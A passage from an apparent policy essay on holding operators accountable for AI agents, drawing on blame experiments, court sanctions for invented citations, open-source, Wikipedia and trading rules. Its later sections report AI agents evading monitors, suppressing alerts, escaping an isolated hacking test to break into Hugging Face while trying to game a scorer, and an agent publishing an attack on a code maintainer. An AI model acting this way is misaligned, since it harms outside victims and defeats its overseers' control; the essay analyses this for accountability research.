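The players were anonymous, but each receiver could see whether A had delegated and could take points from A directly. Blame still shifted away from A, even though receivers knew exactly what A had done. Tracing an agent's actions to its operator would therefore not by itself make people hold the operator fully responsible.

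How much blame an AI agent can absorb probably depends on whether people see it as more like a colleague or a die. Using a die reduced A's punishment by only about 36%, and A remained the main target. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that blame shifts even to an intermediary who can choose only between two unfair outcomes, but not to one who merely starts a random draw. An intermediary apparently has to make a choice to attract blame, and an agent that writes its own insults appears to make one. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a November 2026 experiment with a fictional legal decision, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale as the AI's involvement rose from low to high, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The human also had less control in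 the scenarios with more AI involvement, so some of this shift may be fair.

Delegation does not always protect the person who delegates. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, a decision-maker could use a spokesperson to announce an unfair division. Recipients punished both more often and more heavily than when the decision-maker announced it, because of how the spokespersons delivered the message. An operator who makes a decision and leaves the agent to announce it could similarly attract more anger if the agent announces it badly. In the matplotlib case, if the operator's account is true, the agent made the decision as well, which is closer to Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment.

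A court can refuse to shift blame to the agent, as AB 316 requires in California, but colleagues, customers and volunteers can blame whomever they choose. If they mostly blame the agent, its operator will have less to fear from publicity than an employer who broke safety rules.

### Vague instructions and convenient ignorance

People who delegate to a machine may also behave worse because they never have to tell it to do something wrong. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tasks that gave people a reason to cheat. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves, while others had a machine report it. Those who delegated could give the machine explicit rules for what to report for each roll, choose examples for it to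 learn from, or set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

How people instructed the AI greatly affected their honesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for the AI, and between 12% and 16% when they only had to set a goal. A rule such as "report a six when you see a two" is an order to lie, whereas people who turn a dial towards profit can collect the money without giving that order. Dishonesty increased whether people chose to delegate or had to.

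Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for other people and for large language models. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest requests, though the requests they received were not always more dishonest. Adding a task-specific prohibition reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Current models may refuse more often, but the effect of setting a vague goal does not depend on the model, because it comes from the person giving the instruction.

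Most instructions to agents are goals rather than specific actions, so nobody had to write "attack the maintainer" in MJ Rathbun's character file for the agent to do it. Someone who wanted trouble could have written the same file as someone who never thought about it, which makes it difficult to hold either to account.

Operators can also avoid finding out what the agent is doing. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, using an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When they saw explanations revealing that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, they were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to ask for the predictions and avoid the explanations. They did this less when the explanations seemed purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.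 People avoided information that might have obliged them to give up money, and an operator has a similar reason not to read the logs of a profitable agent.

Neither Bartling and Fischbacher nor Köbis and colleagues varied whether others knew who the delegator was, so neither tested whether naming the delegator would undo these effects. The die-roll task could test this with three groups. One would delegate anonymously, another would know that their names would appear beside the results, and a third would know that their exact instructions would appear as well. A name beside a suspicious run of sixes would embarrass some people, but they could still blame the machine. Publishing the instructions would make that much harder for anyone who wrote an explicit rule. It would make less difference for people who set a goal, unless readers understood what the goal was likely to produce.

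### Real names on comments

Websites have tested real-name rules on a much larger scale than any laboratory has, though for comments that people wrote themselves. From July 2007, a South Korean law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users could still appear under a nickname, so the law worked like identity escrow. By the government's count, malicious comments made up 13.9% of the total in 2007 and 13.0% in 2008.

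Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, did find a statistically significant fall in uninhibited comments overall. The effect seems to have been real but modest. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in August 2012, finding no evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully and noting that users had moved to foreign websites. By then, thieves had stolen the personal details of about 35 million users of two Korean services.

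People are not reliably milder when their names are public, either. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website over three years. Commenters who showed their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. The researchers suggest that many of these commenters believed they were defending a social norm against somebody who had broken it. A person who thinks an attack is justified has little reason to hide, and a real name makes the attack more credible.

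These commenters chose whether to show their names, so we can't tell from the comparison what would have happened if the website had named everyone. Angrier people may have been more willing to sign. Still, the study undermines the idea that people are ashamed of their aggression and will stop once others can see who they are. Some operators would be proud of an agent that publicly attacked a company or politician they despised, and would register it in their own name.

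The evidence from online comments applies less directly to careless operators. Having their name attached can make commenters reconsider what they wrote before posting it, but operators first have to read what the agent wrote. Careless operators may also be easier to influence than angry commenters, because they have no cause to defend and might only need a reason to check.

### A safety lead in a team of agents

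People can be less inclined to check when someone else is involved. In flight simulations, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, according to *Check the box!*. Teams of AI agents have a similar problem. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why these teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

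This is only an analogy for human operators, because an agent that becomes safety lead has no job or reputation to protect. The title works as an instruction, and the model has had extensive training in following instructions. Putting a human operator's name on a credential gives them no new instruction and can affect them only through what they expect other people to do about it. The safety lead also has the task of looking for problems from the start, whereas a trace may lead to an operator who never thought of checking as their job. A company could copy the arrangement by assigning one employee to review a particular agent's work and giving them time to do it. A credential that carries only the company's name doesn't show whether anyone there has that task.

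## Four fields where a named person already answers for automated work

Most laboratory studies of accountability last an hour or two, and the participants have little to lose. Courts, open-source projects, Wikipedia and stock exchanges have made people answer for the output of software for years, and a mistake there can end a career or a company. These arrangements are not experiments and have no anonymous group for comparison. But the four fields differ in who notices a mistake and what happens next, which helps explain why having a name on the work only sometimes makes people check it.

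### Lawyers and invented citations

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion, and people without a lawyer to sign their own. The signer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports the legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. Lawyers can delegate the research but not this duty, so a lawyer who signs a motion is responsible for a precedent invented by a junior colleague or ChatGPT, and the law firm normally is too. The rule limits any sanction to what will deter the signer and others in a similar position from repeating the conduct.

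Language models sometimes cite court cases that don't exist, an error known as hallucination. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found that somebody had relied on such material. Its best-known entry is Mata v. Avianca, in which New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and cited at least six nonexistent decisions in their filing. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two of the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

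Newspapers around the world covered the case, so lawyers who used AI afterwards had good reason to know the danger. The number of similar cases rose anyway. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026. It found 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to that date. Another 885 American entries involved people representing themselves.

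*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a worldwide total of 2,334 cases by 23 November, but new cases seem to be declining. The database had 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure will rise, because the quarter had more than five weeks left and some decisions take time to reach the database.

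These totals can't show whether lawyers became more careful, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with AI. American entries involving lawyers grew about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. The risk in each AI-assisted filing would be unchanged if the number of such filings also grew fifteenfold, and would have halved if it grew thirtyfold. The closest thing to a usage figure covers people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a University of Miami study of civil rights and some other federal cases, estimated that 13.9% of the complaints they wrote without a standard form showed signs of AI in the writing style.

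The database also contains only mistakes that a court noticed and discussed. As judges learn what to look for, the count can rise even if lawyers check as carefully as before. The decline during 2026 is more informative because lawyers probably haven't cut back on using AI, though some judges may have tired of writing about the problem.

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson are less optimistic about the free versions of ChatGPT. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they gave eight generations of these models the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The models improved substantially after GPT-3.5, but the progress did not last, and GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong. Newer models have appeared since, so the test doesn't rule out Charlotin's explanation.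 If he is right, filings may have improved without lawyers checking more than they used to.

Tougher punishment is a less likely cause. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports financial sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 cases from 2026 up to 27 July (9%). Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 59 to 21. Some of the newer cases may still end in a penalty, and the figures include people without lawyers, whom judges often only warn. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that lawyers caught in 2026 faced a greater risk of punishment than those caught in 2025.

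When lawyers have to pay, the amount is usually small. Vaquill found payments of more than a dollar, including payments towards the other side's legal fees, in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the court found that deleting the invented cases while keeping the legal claims attached to them was a cover-up. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, and for most lawyers a suspension would matter much more than $3,000.

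Some lawyers have repeated the mistake after paying for it. A federal judge in Pennsylvania fined Raja Rajan $5,000 for a second set of invented citations, after an earlier fine of $2,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026). Rajan had asked for a penalty of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions. The judge refused and said a third instance would lead to a disciplinary referral. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports a new accusation against Gordon Rees, a large firm, after an earlier incident cost it more than $50,000. These cases don't show that fines generally fail, because a lawyer who starts checking citations after a fine doesn't appear in the database again.

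Courts also consider what lawyers do after someone finds the mistake. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviews 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and finds that those who promptly admitted the error were much less likely to suffer serious consequences. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered before a hearing that cases he had cited were invented, kept quiet, and then falsely blamed an intern. He served a 90-day suspension. Blaming someone else made things worse for him, whereas delegators in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment escaped much of the punishment.

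Lawyers face closer scrutiny than most people who run agents. In a contested case, opposing lawyers are paid to look for weaknesses in each filing. They often find invented cases, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Anyone with a good legal database can check whether a case exists, and so can software. An AI agent that Liu and colleagues tested caught every nonexistent case in their sample, but it caught only 18% of wrong page references because free databases often lack official page numbers.

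Almost any lawyer who weighed the risk would look up the citations, because their name is on the filing, their opponent is likely to spot an invented case, and checking takes minutes. Many of the lawyers in the database may never have weighed that risk. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the overwhelming majority worked alone or in small firms, where there may be no colleague to review a draft. But small practices are common in the United States, so they would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers were equally careless.

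Florida has made the duty more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to the state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. A general duty of reasonable inquiry already implies this, but the new rule specifies what lawyers must check. Similarly, people in the recruitment experiment checked more after a specific warning about errors than after a reminder that they were responsible.

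### Open-source contributors

Open-source projects identify people much more loosely. Many accept reports and code from any account on a site such as GitHub, and people can usually open one with only an email address.

The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay bug bounties of $500 to $10,000 for reports of security flaws. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, covers a talk by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. He said that after people began asking chatbots to find flaws and forwarding the answers, the share of reports describing a genuine security flaw fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. A report from May 2025 looked credible and included output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function it discussed did not exist in curl.

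If one report in 25 earned the minimum payment, each would bring in $20 on average for a few minutes' work, while the maintainers would have to investigate all 25. Putting an account name on each report did not stop submitters from shifting the work of checking them onto the maintainers.

Stenberg added a form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming worked to some degree, presumably on people who used a name others knew, but the junk reports continued.

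The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, and early data suggested that this made little difference either. Then the reports became much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reports that junk was no longer a problem after curl returned to the reporting site HackerOne in March. About 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI, and almost all of them involved AI. The reporters were no easier to identify than in January. Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but most of the improvement probably came from AI models becoming better at finding real flaws.

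Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them, and curl was now receiving about twice as many as in 2025. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* that maintainers can't ignore them, because that would leave users exposed to real flaws. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, which Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

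Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026 that some code contributors seemed not to understand the changes their agents had made. curl now allows each contributor only two open code submissions at a time. The limit applies whether or not they use AI, so nobody has to prove how they wrote the code. However, a person with several accounts could get around it.

A strict identity check, such as requiring a passport, might deter some newcomers from contributing to a project like this. More people had code accepted into curl in 2026 than in any previous year, and in his email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg attributes much of the increase to AI giving newcomers help and confidence.

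The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, requires more of contributors than curl does. Each patch, or proposed change, needs a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name and email address, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The project accepts a pseudonym if it is a known identity, but not an anonymous contribution. The project's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents from adding this line. The human who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code and take responsibility for it.

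This resembles a lawyer's signature, although maintainers can't impose fines as a court can. The rule came out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Maintainers can't tell from a patch whether the contributor read it, so they have to notice bad work and remember who sent it.

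The project also wanted contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that it has dropped this requirement, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes the change as a proposal. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the contributor can explain this in the accompanying message. The developers evidently see less need for a permanent label than for a person who takes responsibility.

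An earlier dispute shows how knowing a contributor's employer or university can make a ban more effective. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had used invented identities to send the kernel deliberately flawed patches and test whether reviewers would catch them. In 2021, a student in the same group sent poor patches from a university address and attributed them to an automated code checker. The maintainers banned contributions from the whole university, and its computer science department suspended the research. The ban also blocked innocent contributors, but banning only the invented identities would have achieved almost nothing.

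### Wikipedia bot operators

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia have long run bots, programs that edit pages automatically, for instance to repair links or undo vandalism. The site's bot policy requires operators to describe a task publicly and get it approved before the bot starts work. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, reviews the request and usually asks for a short trial. The bot edits from a separate account that identifies its operator. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits and must answer questions about them and repair any damage.

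Most operators use a pseudonym, and Wikipedia doesn't need their legal names to apply these rules. Many have built a good reputation over years of editing and would lose it if they switched to a new pseudonym. In this respect they are more like the freelance programmer with a ten-year-old account than the operator of MJ Rathbun.

Each page's public history shows which account made each change, so editors can trace a bot's mistake to its operator and restore the earlier version. But they may take a while to notice the mistake, because the list of recent changes hides approved bots' edits by default. An administrator can block a malfunctioning bot at once, before anyone has decided whether its operator was careless. The operator can then fix the program while continuing to edit by hand.

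Operators can also face personal penalties. In 2012, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a group of elected volunteers that settles serious disputes, banned a prolific bot operator from all automated editing. The operator had repeatedly broken the rules despite being known and having much to lose.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) found that bots on English Wikipedia undid other bots' changes an average of 105 times each from 2001 to 2010, while human editors undid one another's about three times each. The difference partly reflects how many more edits bots make, so it doesn't by itself show that bots caused constant trouble despite the approval process.

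Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, found that most of the bots' reversals of each other's edits were routine maintenance. At the time, for example, each article contained its own links to versions in other languages. If someone moved an article, one bot might correctly remove a link that another bot had correctly added years earlier. Both operators would have wanted that change, so an operator who prevented such reversals would have made Wikipedia worse.

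Bots can also protect the site from other people's damage. ClueBot NG undoes edits that it classifies as vandalism. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that vandalism and other damaging edits stayed up almost twice as long when the bot was down. Its operators still deliberately let some vandalism through. A setting that caught more would also undo more edits by people trying to help. This restraint may owe as much to concern for newcomers as to fear of a block.

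Neither the 2013 study nor the two studies of bot conflict compared approved bots with similar bots that didn't need approval. Wikipedia's approval process also screens out people who can't explain what their bot will do or won't wait for a trial, which creates the same selection problem as voluntary signing.

### Trading firms

Trading has the most precise identification rules of the four fields. Since January 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules have required orders on exchanges to carry codes for the algorithm or person responsible for the decision to trade and for how the firm carried it out. The codes for people are based on official details such as a national identity number and aren't public. A firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and to the trader, trading desk or client responsible, and to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

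The Securities and Exchange Board of India extended similar controls to small investors in a circular of February 2025, which took full effect in April 2026 after several delays. Every automated order carries an identifier from the exchange. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send more than a set number of orders a second, initially ten. The broker is responsible for the algorithms that trade through it, which gives it a reason to know its customers. An exchange can use the identifier to shut off one algorithm without stopping the broker's other customers.

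Like agent IDs, these tags help people stop the right program quickly, even if its operator was careless. Researchers would struggle to measure whether the tags also make firms more careful. In Europe, the tags became compulsory on the same day as detailed requirements to test algorithms, limit order sizes and monitor trading, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate their effects.

### Knight Capital's loss

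Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In 2012 a software error nearly destroyed it, although the exchanges knew whose orders they were receiving and Knight had its own money at risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an order the following year.

1. In late July, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the markets. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no second technician check the installation.

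2. The new software used a setting that had previously activated an old trading function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.

3. On the morning of 1 August, before trading began, an internal system sent 97 emails to staff mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

4. When the market opened, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It could no longer tell when it had completed an order, so it kept buying and selling.

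5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Power Peg then started on those servers as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million. The exchanges cancelled the trades in only a few stocks, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss. It needed a $400 million rescue within a week and merged with a competitor in 2013.

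The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm. A bigger fine could hardly have given Knight a stronger reason to have someone check eight servers. Knight's orders also hurt outsiders by distorting prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the fact that others bore some of the harm doesn't explain the failure, because careful installation was overwhelmingly in Knight's own interest.

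A similar failure occurred in London in May 2022, under trading rules that Britain had inherited from the EU. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million worth of shares mistakenly created a $444 billion basket to sell. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up window had displayed only the first 18 of 711 warnings and let the trader dismiss them all unread. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million two years later. The automatic controls stopped more than half of the mistaken order, but the trader's accountability did not ensure that they read the warnings.

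### How the four fields compare

| Field | Who answers for the work | Who usually finds mistakes | Speed and size of the penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US court filings | The lawyer who signed, under a legal name | Opposing lawyers, sometimes the judge | Often weeks or months; median payment of $3,000, sometimes suspension | Recorded cases rose until early 2026, then fell |
| curl | The holder of an account that is easy to replace | Maintainers | Immediate ban, which costs the person little | Junk reports survived bans, then nearly vanished as AI improved |
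| Linux kernel | A contributor with a known identity | Maintainers who review the code | Rejection or a ban, sometimes affecting an employer or university | No figures on how carefully people review AI-written code |
| Wikipedia bots | An operator, usually with a long-used pseudonym | Other editors | Immediate block; sometimes a ban on automation | Most apparent conflicts between bots were routine maintenance |
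| Trading | The firm, with codes for algorithms and people | The firm's staff and systems, and exchanges | Immediate losses; fines a year or more later | Enormous errors still occurred at fully identified firms |

An identity that is hard to replace seems more useful than a legal name. Wikipedia manages its bots mostly through pseudonyms, while Knight and many of the sanctioned lawyers worked under their real names, so legal names don't explain the pattern. curl's bans failed because a new account was as good as the old one, whereas an experienced Wikipedia operator can't easily replace a reputation, and a lawyer can't easily replace a licence.

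It also helps if someone else has a reason to look for mistakes and can find them easily. Opposing lawyers can look up a citation in minutes and may gain an advantage by exposing a false one. curl's maintainers had just as strong a reason to check, but a convincing false report could take hours to disprove, and they gained nothing by disproving it. Most people who receive an agent's messages are more like the maintainers than the lawyers in this respect.

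Wikipedia's trials and the trading limits can prevent harm without relying on anyone's fear of punishment. They work best when the task is narrow. A few dozen trial edits reveal a lot about a bot that fixes links but would reveal much less about an agent that decides for itself what to write and whom to contact.

The evidence that naming people causes any of this is weak. Each field introduced identification along with approval, professional training, technical limits or human review, so the effect of identification alone is hard to isolate. AI models were also improving while courts and curl changed how they dealt with mistakes. The records also overrepresent failures, because nobody keeps a list of the invented citations that lawyers found and removed before filing.

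Florida's new rule makes a better test possible. Researchers could draw random samples of filings from before and after the change, in Florida and in states that kept their old rules, and run the same citation checker on all of them. The resulting error rates would include mistakes that no court noticed, and improvements in AI would affect Florida and the other states alike. If Florida's error rate fell more, the requirement to verify citations would be a plausible cause. But the test couldn't show the effect of a name by itself, because lawyers in every state were already signing their filings.

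## What operators can foresee and control

Lawyers who use AI know to check for invented citations. Someone who runs a general-purpose agent has no such obvious mistake to check for, and MJ Rathbun's operator apparently never imagined the attack on Shambaugh. How much tracing can achieve therefore depends on which harms a careful operator could have foreseen, and which they could have prevented without foreseeing them.

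### The act, the kind of harm, and the limit

Hardly anyone can predict an exact act, such as a particular agent publishing a particular post about Scott Shambaugh, and the same is true of human employees. The kind of harm is much easier to foresee. An operator who gives an agent a blog, strong opinions and an instruction not to back down could guess that it might publish something unfair about somebody. An operator can also limit harm without foreseeing anything in particular, just as a parent can limit a teenager's spending with a $50 prepaid card without guessing what the teenager will buy.

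Liability for negligence usually requires that a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The standard British example is Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963). Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held that there was liability because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

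Soon afterwards, the Court of Appeal decided a similar case the other way. A factory worker had knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt, burning a colleague. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the judges treated an eruption as a different kind of harm.

The result can therefore depend on how broadly a court describes what happened. MJ Rathbun's operator would call it a researched personal attack in revenge for a code review, which sounds bizarre, while Shambaugh would call it false statements about someone the agent had dealt with, which sounds like an ordinary risk of letting software publish without review. California's AB 316 allows this dispute because it keeps the defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The operator's description was more persuasive in February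 2026 than it would be now, because anyone who sets up a similar agent today does so after months of news coverage about the first one.

### When it pays to find out

Operators who don't know how risky their agent is can often learn more by running it for a week on copies of real projects, reading its drafts, or searching for reports of trouble with the same software. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed when the threat of liability makes people acquire such information. Gathering it takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it could change how much care they take.

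Suppose an operator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that their agent is risky. Without supervision, a risky agent would do $400 of harm a month on average and a safe one $10. Supervision costs $60 and, for simplicity, prevents all harm. The operator must pay for whatever harm others trace to them. A test would reveal whether the agent is risky.

| Share of harm traced | Cheapest choice without a test | Average cost if the test were free | Most that the test is worth |
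|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Let it run: $8.80 | $8.80 | $0 |
| 50% | Let it run: $44 | $16 | $28 |
| 100% | Supervise: $60 | $20 | $40 |
| 100%, with penalties ten times the harm | Supervise: $60 | $60 | $0 |

When only a tenth of the harm is traced to the operator, a risky agent costs them just $40 a month, so they would not spend $60 on supervision even after a bad test result. With perfect tracing, the test lets them supervise only if the agent is risky, and their average cost falls to 0.2 × $60 + 0.8 × $10 = $20. If the penalties were ten times as large, they would supervise even a safe agent, so the test would again be useless to them. Outsiders would then be well protected, though often at needless expense.

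A proper test of an agent that chooses its own tasks could easily cost more than $40 a month. Without the test, an operator facing perfect tracing would supervise the agent, and one who expected others to trace half the harm would let it run, but neither would know whether it was safe unsupervised. The cost matters less if operators share it. A test worth $40 a month to each of 1,000 operators would be worth running for up to $40,000 a month, which is a reason for developers or public bodies to run it and publish the results.

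The table assumes strict liability. When every harm is traceable and victims recover exactly what they lost, the test saves the operator as much as it saves everyone combined, so the operator pays for the information when it is worth the cost. This is Shavell's result for strict liability, but under a negligence rule the result depends on how courts define carelessness.

Suppose now that only one set-up in ten is risky. Unsupervised agents then do an average of $49 of harm a month, which is less than the $60 that supervision costs. If a court judged operators by what they actually knew, it would not expect an operator who had run no test to supervise, and that operator would owe nothing. An operator who tested and got a bad result would have to start paying for supervision. Testing can therefore only cost the operator money, although it would save everyone together an average of $34 a month.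 A court can stop operators from benefiting from ignorance by asking what they should have known, but it then has to work out what a reasonable test would have cost and shown, which is hard if the agent's software has changed several times since.

### How closely operators watch

The best figures on everyday supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

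People seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, which may be a better use of their attention. Anthropic also reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. A rate that high is sensible if nearly all the requests are harmless, but it could also mean that users have stopped reading them, as in the automation-bias experiments, and the figures don't show which.

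They also come from people who are mostly working on their own code. These users suffer if the agent deletes the wrong file, so they have a strong reason to intervene. A user gets no such signal when an agent wastes a stranger's time. MJ Rathbun's operator rarely interrupted the agent, and mostly did so to tell it not to ask.

Companies can have a second AI model read an agent's actions and its written reasoning, the text in which many models work through a problem before they act. This lets companies supervise agents at a scale no person could manage, but it is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when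 asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

OpenAI has reported similar problems with the agents it uses internally. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites the company's October disclosure that some of these agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a later OpenAI report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

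These findings matter most for acts that leave little visible trace, such as a break-in. An operator who wants to prevent another post like the one about Shambaugh can read posts before they go out and doesn't need to see the agent's reasoning. The decline in monitoring is therefore a bigger problem for large companies with thousands of agents than for a hobbyist with one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

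In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. Some found a way to exchange messages and later to get online, and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face.

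METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test made no such check. The agents broke into another company's systems because of a mistaken belief about the grading, and they gained nothing from it.

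No operator could have predicted that chain of events in detail. Even a specialist who spent days investigating it for METR titled her account on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents behave in related ways for weeks. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
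|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders connected it to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that an intruder had gained full control of it | They took the service offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
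| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected a break-in that had begun on 11 July | It removed the intruders, told the police, and published an account on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the break-in | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity | They contacted Hugging Face and connected the two investigations |

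Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before the operator did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company recognised the attacker as an autonomous agent system but did not know whose model it was using. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The analysis reconstructed what the intruders had done but did not identify who was responsible.

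The two companies identified the source by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

A signed identity would probably not have helped much. The agents got online by a route OpenAI had not meant to give them and used other people's credentials, so there is little reason to think they would have attached a company signature. Faster identification would also have come too late to prevent the break-in, which was over by 13 July. The warnings in May and June were far more useful, and OpenAI did not need tracing to act on them.

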